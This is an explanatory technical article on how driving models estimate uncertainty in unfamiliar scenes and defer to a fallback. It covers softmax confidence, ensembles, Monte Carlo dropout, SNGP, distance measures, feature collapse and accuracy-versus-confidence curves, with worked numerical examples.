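# Distance-aware accuracy and safe deferral: testing whether a driving model knows when a scene is unfamiliar

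## Unfamiliar driving scenes and how a model expresses doubt

Distance-aware accuracy describes how a machine-learning model's accuracy varies with the distance of each input from the model's training data. In automated driving, engineers can use it to test whether errors are more common in scenes unlike the training data, and whether the model's own reliability scores also drop in those scenes. A vehicle can use these scores for deferral, handing the decision to a fallback when a score falls below a threshold. The fallback may be a slower speed, a simpler controller, a stop, a driver or a remote operator.

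Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several models to imitate recorded drives in one town of the CARLA driving simulator. Those drives included no roundabouts, no hills and only right-angled turns. One of the models, the Deep Imitative Model, rates candidate paths by how likely the demonstrating driver would be to take them. Models of this type had completed nearly all their routes in a second town with similar roads. On roundabouts, the Deep Imitative Model reached its destination without an infraction in 20% of 50 trials. Its ratings gave no usable warning before the crashes, because it rated the wrong paths it planned as if they were ordinary ones.

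### What the model outputs and when it is right

A driving model is a neural network, and what counts as an error depends on its output. A classifier gives one label to an image or part of an image, such as the type of a traffic sign, and the label is right when it matches a human annotator's. A segmentation network labels every pixel with a class such as road, pavement or car. Testers can count the share of correct pixels, but road fills a large part of most street images, so they usually report intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the annotation assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. Testers then average the result over all classes. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) reached 67.5% on CamVid, a set of street images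 with 11 classes.

A planner returns a trajectory, a series of future positions for its own vehicle, and a trajectory predictor does the same for neighbouring vehicles. The usual measure of error is the average displacement error, the mean distance in metres between the predicted and recorded positions. The final displacement error uses only the last position. Roundabouts can still produce large errors. *AutoE2E* (2026) shows one where a current model's average displacement error was 15.08 m before fine-tuning and 6.50 m after, though this is a single scene picked for variety.

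A displacement error has no natural cut-off between right and wrong, and a small one does not guarantee safe driving. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compares simulated drives by one planner, VaVAM. Plans from drives that ended in a collision lay closer to the human path (median 1.2 m) than plans from completed drives (2.0 m). Measuring a planner's accuracy therefore requires choosing a criterion first, such as an error below two metres or no collision, and different criteria can rank the same plans differently.

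### In-distribution and out-of-distribution scenes

A scene is in-distribution when it resembles the scenes in the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) put this in terms of probability in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. They call a new scene a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of inputs x and labels y in the training set.

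They distinguish a change in appearance from a change in content. Fog, night or overexposure alters the whole image while the things in it stay familiar, so P(x) ≈ 0 but P(y) > 0. When there is an unknown object, the image as a whole looks ordinary, but a patch of it holds something whose label has almost no probability under the training data. Their example is an aeroplane shown to a model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

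A roundabout fits neither description well, because the asphalt, kerbs and cars are familiar and the light may be perfect, but the layout and the way traffic moves through it are new. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, study changes of this sort and note that public datasets hold many straight lanes and few traffic circles. Changes in behaviour can be even harder to see. For their tests, they altered a single time step in a neighbouring car's past track and kept the motion physically plausible, so that a human observer would struggle to notice. Schmidt and colleagues' definition applies to one sample at a time, and they leave changes that unfold over several moments to future work.

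A scene is OOD only relative to a particular training set, so human intuition about what is odd on a road is a poor guide to what is odd for a given network. Schmidt and colleagues point out that fog stops being a corner case for a model once fog images enter its training data. They also cite an older taxonomy that lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems that take over the driving under set conditions operate only in traffic jams.

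Some departures from the training data also reduce performance more than others. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) varied one factor at a time in VISTA, a simulator built from real recordings. Moving from rural to urban roads, or from day to night, cut performance by about 31% each, while moderate rain cut it by about 7%. The paper also tested policies built on frozen image features from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on very broad data. These policies stayed above 85% success with three factors changed at once, while every policy without such features fell below 50%. It is not obvious what counts as the training set for the pretrained policies, because their driving data were narrow but the pretraining images very probably included plenty of cities at night.

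### Reading doubt from a network

Doubt, in this literature, is a number that engineers compute from a network's output. In a classifier the last layer produces a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The highest of these probabilities is what most authors mean by confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested what it is worth. The exponential function grows fast, so a modest lead in raw score turns into near-certainty. Their network for handwritten digits gave pure random noise an average confidence of 91%. Another network, trained on ten classes of small photographs, gave pictures of unrelated scenes 72% on average. But its confidence on familiar pictures was usually higher still: a randomly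 drawn familiar picture outscored a randomly drawn unrelated one about 95% of the time. The ranking carried information even where the level was badly misleading. (Whether a confidence of 0.9 goes with nine correct answers in ten is the question of calibration.)

Confidence depends only on the top class, whereas entropy uses all of them:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

If a model gives a pixel probabilities of 0.9 for road and 0.1 for pavement, the entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325. If both probabilities are 0.5, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693, the maximum for two classes. With two classes, entropy and confidence rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order. With three, entropy can distinguish between inputs that have the same confidence. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 0.693, while 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.040, though the confidence is 0.5 in both cases.

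Both numbers come from a single network, which may be consistently wrong with high confidence. An ensemble lets us compare several networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend training about five networks on the same full dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and then averaging their probabilities. The hope is that the networks will agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere.

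The standard measure of disagreement between members is the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. Suppose one member assigns "road" a probability of 0.9 and the other assigns it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each member's own entropy is 0.325, so the disagreement is 0.368. If both members had assigned 0.5, the entropy of the average would still be 0.693, but the disagreement would be zero.

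Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training. If engineers leave it on after training and pass the same image through repeatedly, each pass gives a slightly different answer. The repeated passes take time. Kendall and Gal used 50 passes on a network that needed 150 ms for one, and report that this was about fifty times slower. At about 7.5 seconds per image, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover more than 100 m before the network finished. Hardware has improved much since 2017, but *ELLIPSE* (2026) still describes the delay of ensembles and dropout as prohibitive for real-time robots and favours a method that needs only one pass.

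Trajectories have no class probabilities to compare. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) takes the positions that the members or passes predict for each time step and computes their covariance, which is to say how widely the points scatter around their mean. Filos and colleagues have every ensemble member rate the same plan y in scene x, and use the variance of the ratings:

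u(y) = Var[log q(y | x; θ)]

Here q is the likelihood that a member with weights θ assigns to the plan. The two measures can differ. When two different paths are both sensible, the members' own plans may differ widely even though all members assign a high likelihood to both paths.

### Missing data and noisy scenes

The two-member calculation separates two sources of doubt. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the scene itself. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the boundary between road and pavement as an example. Annotators make mistakes along such edges, so the labels there stay noisy no matter how many images one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data, such as when the training images contain no pavement of the kind in the scene. In an example from Kendall and Gal, their network failed to segment a footpath, and the epistemic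 score rose there but the aleatoric score did not.

They also tested a network trained on CamVid's street scenes on photographs of indoor rooms. The mean epistemic score rose almost ninefold, from 1.36 to 11.8 thousandths, and the aleatoric score rose from 0.111 to 0.264. Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. It stayed flat in a parallel experiment on estimating depth, but it more than doubled in the street experiment, so the two kinds of uncertainty are distinct, though less cleanly separated than the conclusion suggests.

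Researchers disagree about what "epistemic" means. *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about language models, finds the word used for disagreement between models, for the number of models that could explain the data, and for how well the training data support a prediction. The last sense is the one that matters for unfamiliar scenes. Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data would remove, and Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the usual way of measuring it. In Young's construction, all training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, the label depends on a hidden bit. A single example from the second region reveals that bit, which no amount of data from the first can do. A comparable case in driving might be a model that can learn who has priority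 at a roundabout from a few roundabouts but not from ten thousand more hours of motorway driving.

Young also finds that under one kind of training, all members of an ensemble converge on the same function and their disagreement falls to zero, even though the true uncertainty has not changed. Under another, the disagreement reflects the scale of the random starting weights. Both regimes are idealised, and practice lies somewhere between them. Still, agreement among five networks is weak evidence that a scene is familiar until someone has checked that agreement against actual errors.

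### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and the PDM score

The test method also matters. An open-loop test replays a recorded drive and compares the model's plans with what the human driver did, but the plans never move the car. In a closed-loop test the model drives, so every image it receives depends on its earlier steering and braking. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes closed-loop testing as the more faithful measure because real driving works the same way, but adds that safety concerns limit it to simulation. Some tests combine the two methods. In *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, the model receives simulated images and steers freely, while the other cars follow recorded paths and do not react to it.

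The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree, including that open-loop scores often penalise sensible alternatives to the human's path and that closed-loop scores depend on quirks of the simulator. Another reason, which bears directly on OOD scenes, is that the model's own errors affect which situations it meets in a closed-loop test, while an open-loop test includes only situations that a human driver reached. A slight drift towards the kerb can lead to camera views that no recorded drive contains, so a street that is in-distribution in an open-loop test may become OOD partway through a closed-loop one.

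*NAVSIM* (2024) offers a compromise. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simple simulation then moves the car along it while the other road users follow their recorded paths. The result is the PDM score, named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 for an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 for one with a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is progress along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC is 0 if the car comes too close in time to a collision, and C measures comfort. A plan that avoids collisions and near-collisions and rides comfortably but makes 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or about 0.92, though it would score 0 if one wheel left the drivable area.

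The choice of scenes affects the score as much as the formula does. On unfiltered recordings, a dummy planner that held its speed and heading scored 79%, while human drivers scored 91%. After the NAVSIM team removed trivial scenes and those with faulty annotations, the dummy planner's score fell to 22% and the humans' rose to 95%. A later version of the benchmark adds checks for traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. On its hardest scenes, it multiplies the score on the original images by a second score on synthetic ones, as *DriveFuture* (2026) describes.

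*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared open-loop metrics with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in CARLA. Across seven planners, displacement error had no significant rank correlation with the driving score (−0.36). The PDM score had a much stronger correlation (0.90), though across only eight planners and with some reversals in rank. SafeDrive, which had the best collision record of the eight, ranked third on the PDM score and fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also report that the protocol behind these figures scores slowness separately. Their explanation is therefore uncertain, but such penalties matter for deferral because a vehicle that slows down whenever its doubt score rises will do worse on any test that penalizes lost time.

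A fallback also needs time to work. Filos and colleagues, citing research on drivers' reaction times, measured the model's uncertainty four seconds before each crash. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 56 m in that time. A test therefore needs to check whether uncertainty rises where accuracy falls, and whether it rises early enough to act on.

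## Distance awareness: uncertainty that grows away from the training data

One way to make a model's uncertainty rise in unfamiliar scenes is to tie it to distance from the training data. A distance score, d(x), measures how far an input x lies from the training data in a specified space, using a specified formula. A model has distance awareness if its uncertainty rises with this distance.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, defined the property for classifiers. Take a number u(x) that summarises the uncertainty in a prediction, such as its entropy or variance. The model is distance aware if some such number satisfies

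u(x) = v(d(x)), where d(x) = E‖x − x′‖²

Here x′ is a training input drawn at random, E is the average over such draws, and v is a monotonic function. The paper's examples make clear that v should increase, although "monotonic" alone would also allow it to decrease. The double bars stand for distance in a metric suited to the data, such as difference in meaning for sentences.

### Why softmax confidence ignores distance

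An ordinary classifier is not distance-aware. Its early layers turn the input into a list of numbers h(x), called features, and its last layer computes a raw score for each class as a weighted sum of those features. The weights determine the decision boundary, the surface where two classes have equal scores. The gap between the scores grows in proportion to the distance from that surface, and the softmax function turns a larger gap into higher confidence.

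Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with one class at −10 and the other at +10, and the classifier learns a score gap of 0.5x. Its confidence is 0.5 at the boundary and 0.993 at the training points. At x = 100, which is 90 units from the nearest training example, its confidence is within 10⁻²¹ of 1. If we add a second coordinate that has no bearing on the class, an input at (10, 1000) gets the same confidence as a training example at (10, 0).

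Ensembles do not fix this, because every member has the same kind of last layer. Liu and colleagues trained models on two crescent-shaped classes in the plane and tested them on a third group of points far from both. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were uncertain along the boundary between the crescents but confident about the third group.

### The gap between two clusters

The same two clusters show a fault in the formula for d(x). Half the training data are at −10 and half at +10. There are no training data at the midpoint, and every example is 10 units away from it, so d(0) = 100. At +10, half the examples are 0 units away and half are 20, so d(10) = (0 + 400)/2 = 200. Taken literally, the formula gives the empty midpoint a smaller distance from the training data than it gives the points where the data lie.

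This is not a quirk of the example. For ordinary (Euclidean) distance, with m the mean of the training inputs,

E‖x − x′‖² = ‖x − m‖² + a constant

so the score depends only on how far x is from the average training input, however empty the space around that average may be. If half of a set of street images came from bright noon and half from deep night, the brightness of dusk would count as the most familiar of all.

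*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), a longer treatment of the same work, drops the square, which reduces the fault but does not remove it. The average distance is then 10 at the midpoint and (0 + 20)/2 = 10 at the training point, as it is everywhere between −10 and +10. This tie holds only when the clusters have no width. With training points at 9, 10 and 11 and their mirror images, the midpoint still scores 10 but the point at +10 scores 10.33, so the midpoint again counts as closer to the training data. The same happens in two dimensions with four clusters at the corners of a square of side 20, where the empty centre scores 14.1 and each corner 17.1.

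The model that both papers offer as the classic case of distance awareness does not obey either formula. This is the Gaussian process, which predicts at a new point by weighing the training examples by their similarity to it. Similarity falls with distance as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), and the uncertainty is

u(x) = 1 − kᵀVk

where k lists the similarities between x and each training input, and V is a matrix that the training data fix. With one noise-free example at −10 and one at +10, u is 0 at both. At the midpoint both similarities are e⁻⁵⁰, so u is almost exactly 1. That is the behaviour one wants, and it tracks the distance to the nearest examples. The idea behind the definition therefore survives, but an average over all the training data is the wrong way to write it down.

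### Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest repair is to use the distance to the closest training example:

d_NN(x) = min_i ‖x − x_i‖

This gives 10 at the midpoint and 0 at either cluster. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) builds its definition of distance awareness on this form. A single unusual recording can make its surroundings look familiar, so averaging over several neighbours is safer. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) uses the mean distance to the K nearest examples, measured between raw inputs or between features from the network's second-to-last layer. If K is too large, a rare scene can look unfamiliar even though the model trained on it. For example, if a cluster at +10 holds only three examples and K is 5, two of the five neighbours lie 20 units away, and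 a scene in that cluster scores 8 instead of 0.

Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored examples with a summary of each class:

d_M(x) = min_c √[(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)]

The vector μ_c is the mean of the features of class c, and the covariance matrix Σ_c describes how widely they spread in each direction. The formula measures distance in units of that spread. If a class has a standard deviation of 2 along one feature and 0.5 along another, a step of 2 from the mean gives a distance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) computes these means and covariances from the features of an already trained network, which needs no further training.

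Suppose each of the two clusters has a standard deviation of 1. With a separate mean and covariance for each cluster, the midpoint scores 10. With a single mean and covariance for all the data, the midpoint scores 0 and the cluster centres score about 1, which repeats the original fault. This is a practical problem for planners because their training scenes have no classes to divide them by. An engineer would have to group the scenes in some other way first, or use nearest neighbours instead.

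Both scores can only be as good as the features they use. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared many detectors of unfamiliar images and found that the learned feature space largely determines which ones work.

### Feature collapse

Training pushes a classifier to keep the information that separates its classes, but does little to make it keep anything else. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that the classifier may therefore discard much of its input, and that it discards the same part of unfamiliar inputs. It can then map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, which is called feature collapse.

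Filos and colleagues trained their planners in a town with no hills. A network trained there could ignore the slope of the road without making more training errors. It might then produce the same h(x) for a steep street and a flat one, and any distance computed from h(x) would be the same for both. Similarly, in the two-coordinate example, a network that keeps only the first coordinate maps (10, 1000) and (10, 0) to the same point.

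Putting a Gaussian process on top of an ordinary network does not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the two crescents, the uncertainty still largely followed the decision boundary.

### How SNGP works

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) changes a standard network in two places. Spectral normalisation limits how much the hidden layers can distort distances between inputs, and a Gaussian process replaces the last layer and converts distances between features into uncertainty.

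For the hidden layers, the goal is that the features satisfy

L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of inputs, with L₁ above zero. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, and the upper limit keeps tiny changes in the input from producing large changes in the features. SNGP relies on a design common in modern networks, the residual block, which adds a correction g(x) to its input and passes on x + g(x). Suppose the correction never changes by more than α times the change in its input. If α is below 1, the correction cannot cancel the difference between two inputs, so some of that difference gets through. One block then shrinks a distance to no less than 1 − α of its size and stretches it to no more than 1 + α.

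These factors multiply from block to block. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, the network may still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold. At α = 1, which the published proposition allows, the lower limit is zero, so it no longer guarantees that the network keeps different inputs apart.

To hold α down, the training procedure checks each weight matrix after every step. It estimates the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If the norm exceeds a chosen bound c, the procedure scales the matrix down so that its norm equals c. For example, if the norm is 3 and c is 0.9, the procedure multiplies every entry by 0.3.

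The 2022 paper is more cautious than the first about preserving distance. Liu and colleagues write that strict preservation is impossible in practice and probably undesirable. Networks compress large inputs into shorter lists of features, which loses information, and a very tight bound pushes each block towards copying its input. The paper therefore treats c as a setting to tune. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) reports the same trade-off in a different model, where overly tight limits on distortion harmed both predictions and uncertainty estimates.

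The output layer has to be cheap. The cost of an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so SNGP approximates it. The layer passes h(x) through a fixed set of random cosine functions (1,024 in the experiments) to get a vector Φ(x), and learns one weight for each entry. In the final pass through the training data, it also accumulates a matrix

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) Φ_iΦ_iᵀ

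where I is the identity matrix and p_i is the predicted probability for training example i. The variance for a new input is then Φ(x)ᵀ Σ Φ(x). It is small where many training examples have similar features and large where none do. Because of the factor p_i(1 − p_i), an example predicted at 0.5 lowers the variance about 25 times as much as one predicted at 0.99, so the result does not depend on distance alone.

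Finally, the variance has to affect the confidence. One option in the 2022 paper is to divide the raw scores by √(1 + (π/8)·variance) before applying the softmax. With two classes, a score gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.982. A variance of 1 lowers this to 0.967, and a variance of 20 to 0.79. The raw scores also shrink towards zero far from the training data, because no training example is similar enough to support any class, so the predicted probabilities approach equality.

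Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On artificially corrupted test images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.153 for an ordinary network, 0.178 with spectral normalisation alone, 0.175 with the Gaussian process alone and 0.090 with both, so neither change helped without the other. An ensemble of ten networks reached 0.087 and was more accurate on these images (77.9% against 74.6% for SNGP), but it took 38 ms per image, compared with 6 ms for SNGP.

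Later evidence from outside image recognition supports the role of the hidden layers. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, generated artificial target values for 13 tables of real data so that they could compute the true epistemic uncertainty. SNGP was one of the two best of 17 methods at ranking inputs by this uncertainty, with a rank correlation of 0.65. A similar method without spectral normalisation reached 0.38, though its output layer also differed. Adding spectral normalisation to four other methods that derive uncertainty from a single network's features raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11. Ensembles and dropout gained nothing from it, which makes sense because their uncertainty comes from disagreement between predictions.

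### The argument that distance awareness is necessary

Liu and colleagues also argue that a classifier must be distance aware for its uncertainty to be as good as possible. They start by dividing all inputs into a familiar domain and everything outside it. The training data come only from the familiar domain, but the model has to make predictions for all inputs.

They then measure quality with a strictly proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. An example is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the true class counts as 1 and the others as 0. They don't use calibration error because a model that ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequency of each class is still perfectly calibrated.

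The argument depends mostly on the next premise, that the model should minimise its worst possible penalty outside the domain, because the data contain no information about labels there. This is like assuming that an opponent chooses the label after seeing the prediction. With four classes, a prediction of 0.25 for each has a Brier score of 0.75 whatever the label is. A prediction of 0.97 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others scores almost zero if it is right and 1.92 if it is wrong, and the opponent would choose a label that makes it wrong. Any uneven prediction gives some class a probability below 0.25, and the opponent can choose that class to push the score above 0.75. The best strategy is therefore to trust the trained model inside the domain and give all classes equal probability outside it.

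To follow that strategy, a model needs to estimate whether an input belongs to the domain. Liu and colleagues conclude that this requires a good measure of the input's distance from the training data.

The theorem shows that the model needs to distinguish inputs inside the domain from inputs outside it. The mathematics is sound up to that point, but the last step, from membership of the domain to distance from it, is informal. The optimal strategy also switches between two modes, so the proof doesn't require uncertainty to grow gradually.

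Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. SNGP gave a random red wine higher uncertainty than a random white one 98% of the time. To separate being a different kind of wine from being far from the training data, they then selected red and white wines at equal Mahalanobis distance from that data. SNGP fell to 55%, where chance is 50%, and the distance to the ten nearest neighbours scored 57%. The ensemble did best of the 17 methods, at 67%. A classifier trained on examples of both colours could still separate the selected wines 95% of the time. Lower scores were to be expected from methods related to Mahalanobis distance, because the matching removed that distance as a clue. But the selected red wines had higher true uncertainty than the white ones, and SNGP's estimate hardly differed between them.

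The premise about the opponent is also open to doubt. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues call the equal-probability strategy conservative and note that unfamiliar classes often resemble familiar ones. If a model has a class for trucks but none for pickups, "truck" is still a sensible guess for a pickup. Much of what is unfamiliar on a road similarly resembles something familiar. The result also covers only classification, and a planner has no short list of classes over which to spread its probability.

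There is a second argument for distance that needs no opponent. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) considers functions whose output cannot change faster than a known rate L. If both the true function and the network obey that limit, then for any training input x_i

error at x ≤ error at x_i + 2L‖x − x_i‖

The nearest training input usually gives the tightest bound on the error, and this bound grows with distance from that input. The actual error may be far lower. The bound is only useful if L is small. A small L is hard to justify in driving, because when a traffic light turns from green to red, only a few pixels change but the correct action reverses.

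### Which distance matters on a road

Both arguments assume that the distance between inputs is meaningful. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explicitly assumes a metric under which any two inputs at a positive distance differ in meaning, but nobody has such a metric for street scenes.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a change in a scene matters for driving. In a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of √(1,000,000 × 0.01) = 100. Turning a patch of 20 by 50 pixels from black to white, about the size of a distant pedestrian, moves it by √1,000, or about 32. The harmless brightening therefore moves the image about three times as far as the patch, which might require braking.

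Liu and colleagues reply that limits on distortion usually lead a network to preserve meaningful distances, because the upper limit makes it insensitive to small, meaningless changes in pixels. That may happen, but the guarantee does not cover it, because spectral normalisation limits the stretching of Euclidean distances, which at the first layer are distances between pixel values. Postels and colleagues tested whether the preserved distances are meaningful by varying the strength of the constraint in SNGP and similar methods. If they were, a stronger constraint should have made unfamiliar images easier to detect. They found no correlation between the strength of the constraint and detection, and suspect that Euclidean distance between images is not meaningful enough.

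For a planner, distance could also be measured between road layouts or between the recent tracks of neighbouring cars. Each measure would rank the same scenes differently. A roundabout, for instance, can look like the training scenes but have a very different layout, so a distance score means little unless testers name the space they measured it in.

### Changing light in a driving simulator

Postels and colleagues also ran the test most relevant to driving. They trained segmentation networks on images from four towns in the CARLA simulator, all with the midday sun overhead. Then they lowered the sun in steps until it was five degrees below the horizon. They scored each image by its average uncertainty over all pixels.

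To judge the scores, they sorted the images from least to most uncertain and measured how much more accurate the networks were on the least uncertain images than on a random selection. On their scale, 0 means a random order and 100 a perfect one. Softmax entropy scored 25.9, SNGP 66.7 and Monte Carlo dropout 91.2. In the darkest scenes, all the networks tended to label the whole sky as building, and the softmax network was the most confident in this error.

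Postels and colleagues conclude that poor calibration under realistic shifts undermines the practical use of methods like SNGP. Their measure depends only on the order of the images, so it does not test calibration in the usual sense, but that order matters a great deal for a fallback that acts above a threshold. The comparison is also less one-sided than it looks from the scores, because dropout needs many passes per image and SNGP needs one. The test changed only the light and, in a second version with a similar result, the weather, so it did not cover new road layouts.

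### Density, informative features and newer replies

One response is to measure how densely the training data fill the space around an input. *probly* (2026) describes one such method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class. A low density at h(x) indicates epistemic uncertainty, and softmax entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty. But in Postels and colleagues' tests on small images with added noise, the density score ranked CIFAR-10 predictions worse than softmax entropy (34.3 against 43.4), with large variation between training runs.

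Yoon and Kim use the density to adjust the prediction. They rescale the log density to a number s(x) between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the training set, and multiply the raw class scores by s(x). If two classes have scores of 5 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.993 at s = 1, 0.731 at s = 0.2 and 0.5 at s = 0. The prediction therefore becomes uniform far from the data, as it should under the minimax argument. The scale depends on the least typical training example, so a single abnormal recording could lower the minimum and leave unfamiliar scenes with s above zero. Yoon and Kim report better results than earlier single-pass methods on image classification, but they did not test street scenes, so their results do not address the finding there.

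Another approach to preventing feature collapse does not require choosing a distance. Postels and colleagues included a method that trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features, so that it cannot discard much of the input. This method scored 72.5 in the changing light, compared with 66.7 for SNGP, but each figure has a spread of about 4 over three training runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

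A single network is limited because it represents only one function, even when several quite different functions fit the training data equally well, as the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes. For example, a planner might have learned to give way to traffic from the right, or to whichever car is already in the junction. If both rules explain every recorded drive, only an ensemble has a chance of showing that they conflict at a roundabout. The 2022 paper recommends combining the two approaches by building ensembles of SNGP models.

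Ataei and colleagues return to measuring distance between the inputs themselves. They study networks built from splines, smooth curves joined at chosen training points called knots. An earlier method for these networks computed an error bound for each input coordinate separately and added the bounds. With knots at (−1, 0) and (1, 2), the sum is zero at both knots, but also at (−1, 2) and (1, 0), where there are no data. Similarly, a driving model trained on wet roads by day and dry roads by night would treat a wet night as familiar. Their correction adds a term that grows with the distance to the nearest real knot.

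They check the result using sampled distance-awareness, the share of test points at which uncertainty rises as one moves directly away from the nearest knot. The correction raised it from about 85% to between 98% and 99%, on a two-dimensional example and on face data with 100 dimensions. But a model that returned the distance to the nearest knot as its uncertainty would score 100%, whatever errors it made, so the measure doesn't show whether errors grow with that distance. Testing that requires labelled scenes and measuring the model's accuracy at each distance.

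## Accuracy versus confidence: what the curve shows and what it hides

An older test sorts scenes by the model's own confidence instead of by their distance from the training data. The accuracy-versus-confidence curve plots, for every threshold t from 0 to 1, the accuracy on the inputs whose confidence is at least t:

A(t) = correct predictions with confidence ≥ t / all predictions with confidence ≥ t

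The share of inputs that reach the threshold, on which the vehicle acts instead of deferring, is the coverage.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 frames of driving video. On 800 frames its confidence is at least 0.9, and 736 of those labels are right. Of the other 200 labels, 122 are right. If the vehicle acts on every frame, accuracy is 858/1,000, or 85.8%. If it defers whenever confidence is below 0.9, accuracy on the remaining frames is 736/800, or 92.0%, at 80% coverage. Accuracy on the deferred frames is only 61.0%, so confidence helps distinguish right labels from wrong ones. But 64 of the model's 142 errors have confidence of at least 0.9, so the vehicle would still act on them.

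A good curve rises with t and ends close to 1. A flat curve means that confidence is unrelated to correctness, so deferral removes the same proportion of right and wrong answers. If confidence matched the frequency of correct answers, A(t) could never fall below t, because the average confidence of the inputs above t is at least t. A point below the diagonal A(t) = t therefore means that the model is overconfident on those inputs. A point above the diagonal doesn't rule out overconfidence. For example, if the 800 frames have a mean confidence of 0.97, their overconfidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is 0.05, even though their accuracy of 0.92 is above the threshold of 0.9.

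The curve is also cumulative, which makes it easy to misread. Suppose 600 of the 800 frames have a confidence of at least 0.95, and 576 of their labels are right (96%). Then only 160 of the labels for the 200 frames between 0.90 and 0.95 are right (80%). The curve shows 92% at t = 0.9, but a label with a confidence of 0.91 is much less reliable than that.

### The test on digits and letters

This form of the curve comes from the paper in which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters. The networks had no classes for letters, so every answer on a letter counted as an error. A network could therefore reach high accuracy at a high threshold t only by giving letters low confidence. Monte Carlo dropout stayed inaccurate at high thresholds because it gave many letters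 high confidence. The ensembles did much better. Their members' predictions agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

The paper also describes how to use the curve when an application requires a certain accuracy. The designers find the confidence threshold at which the curve reaches that accuracy, and pass every input with confidence below that threshold to a human or a simpler model.

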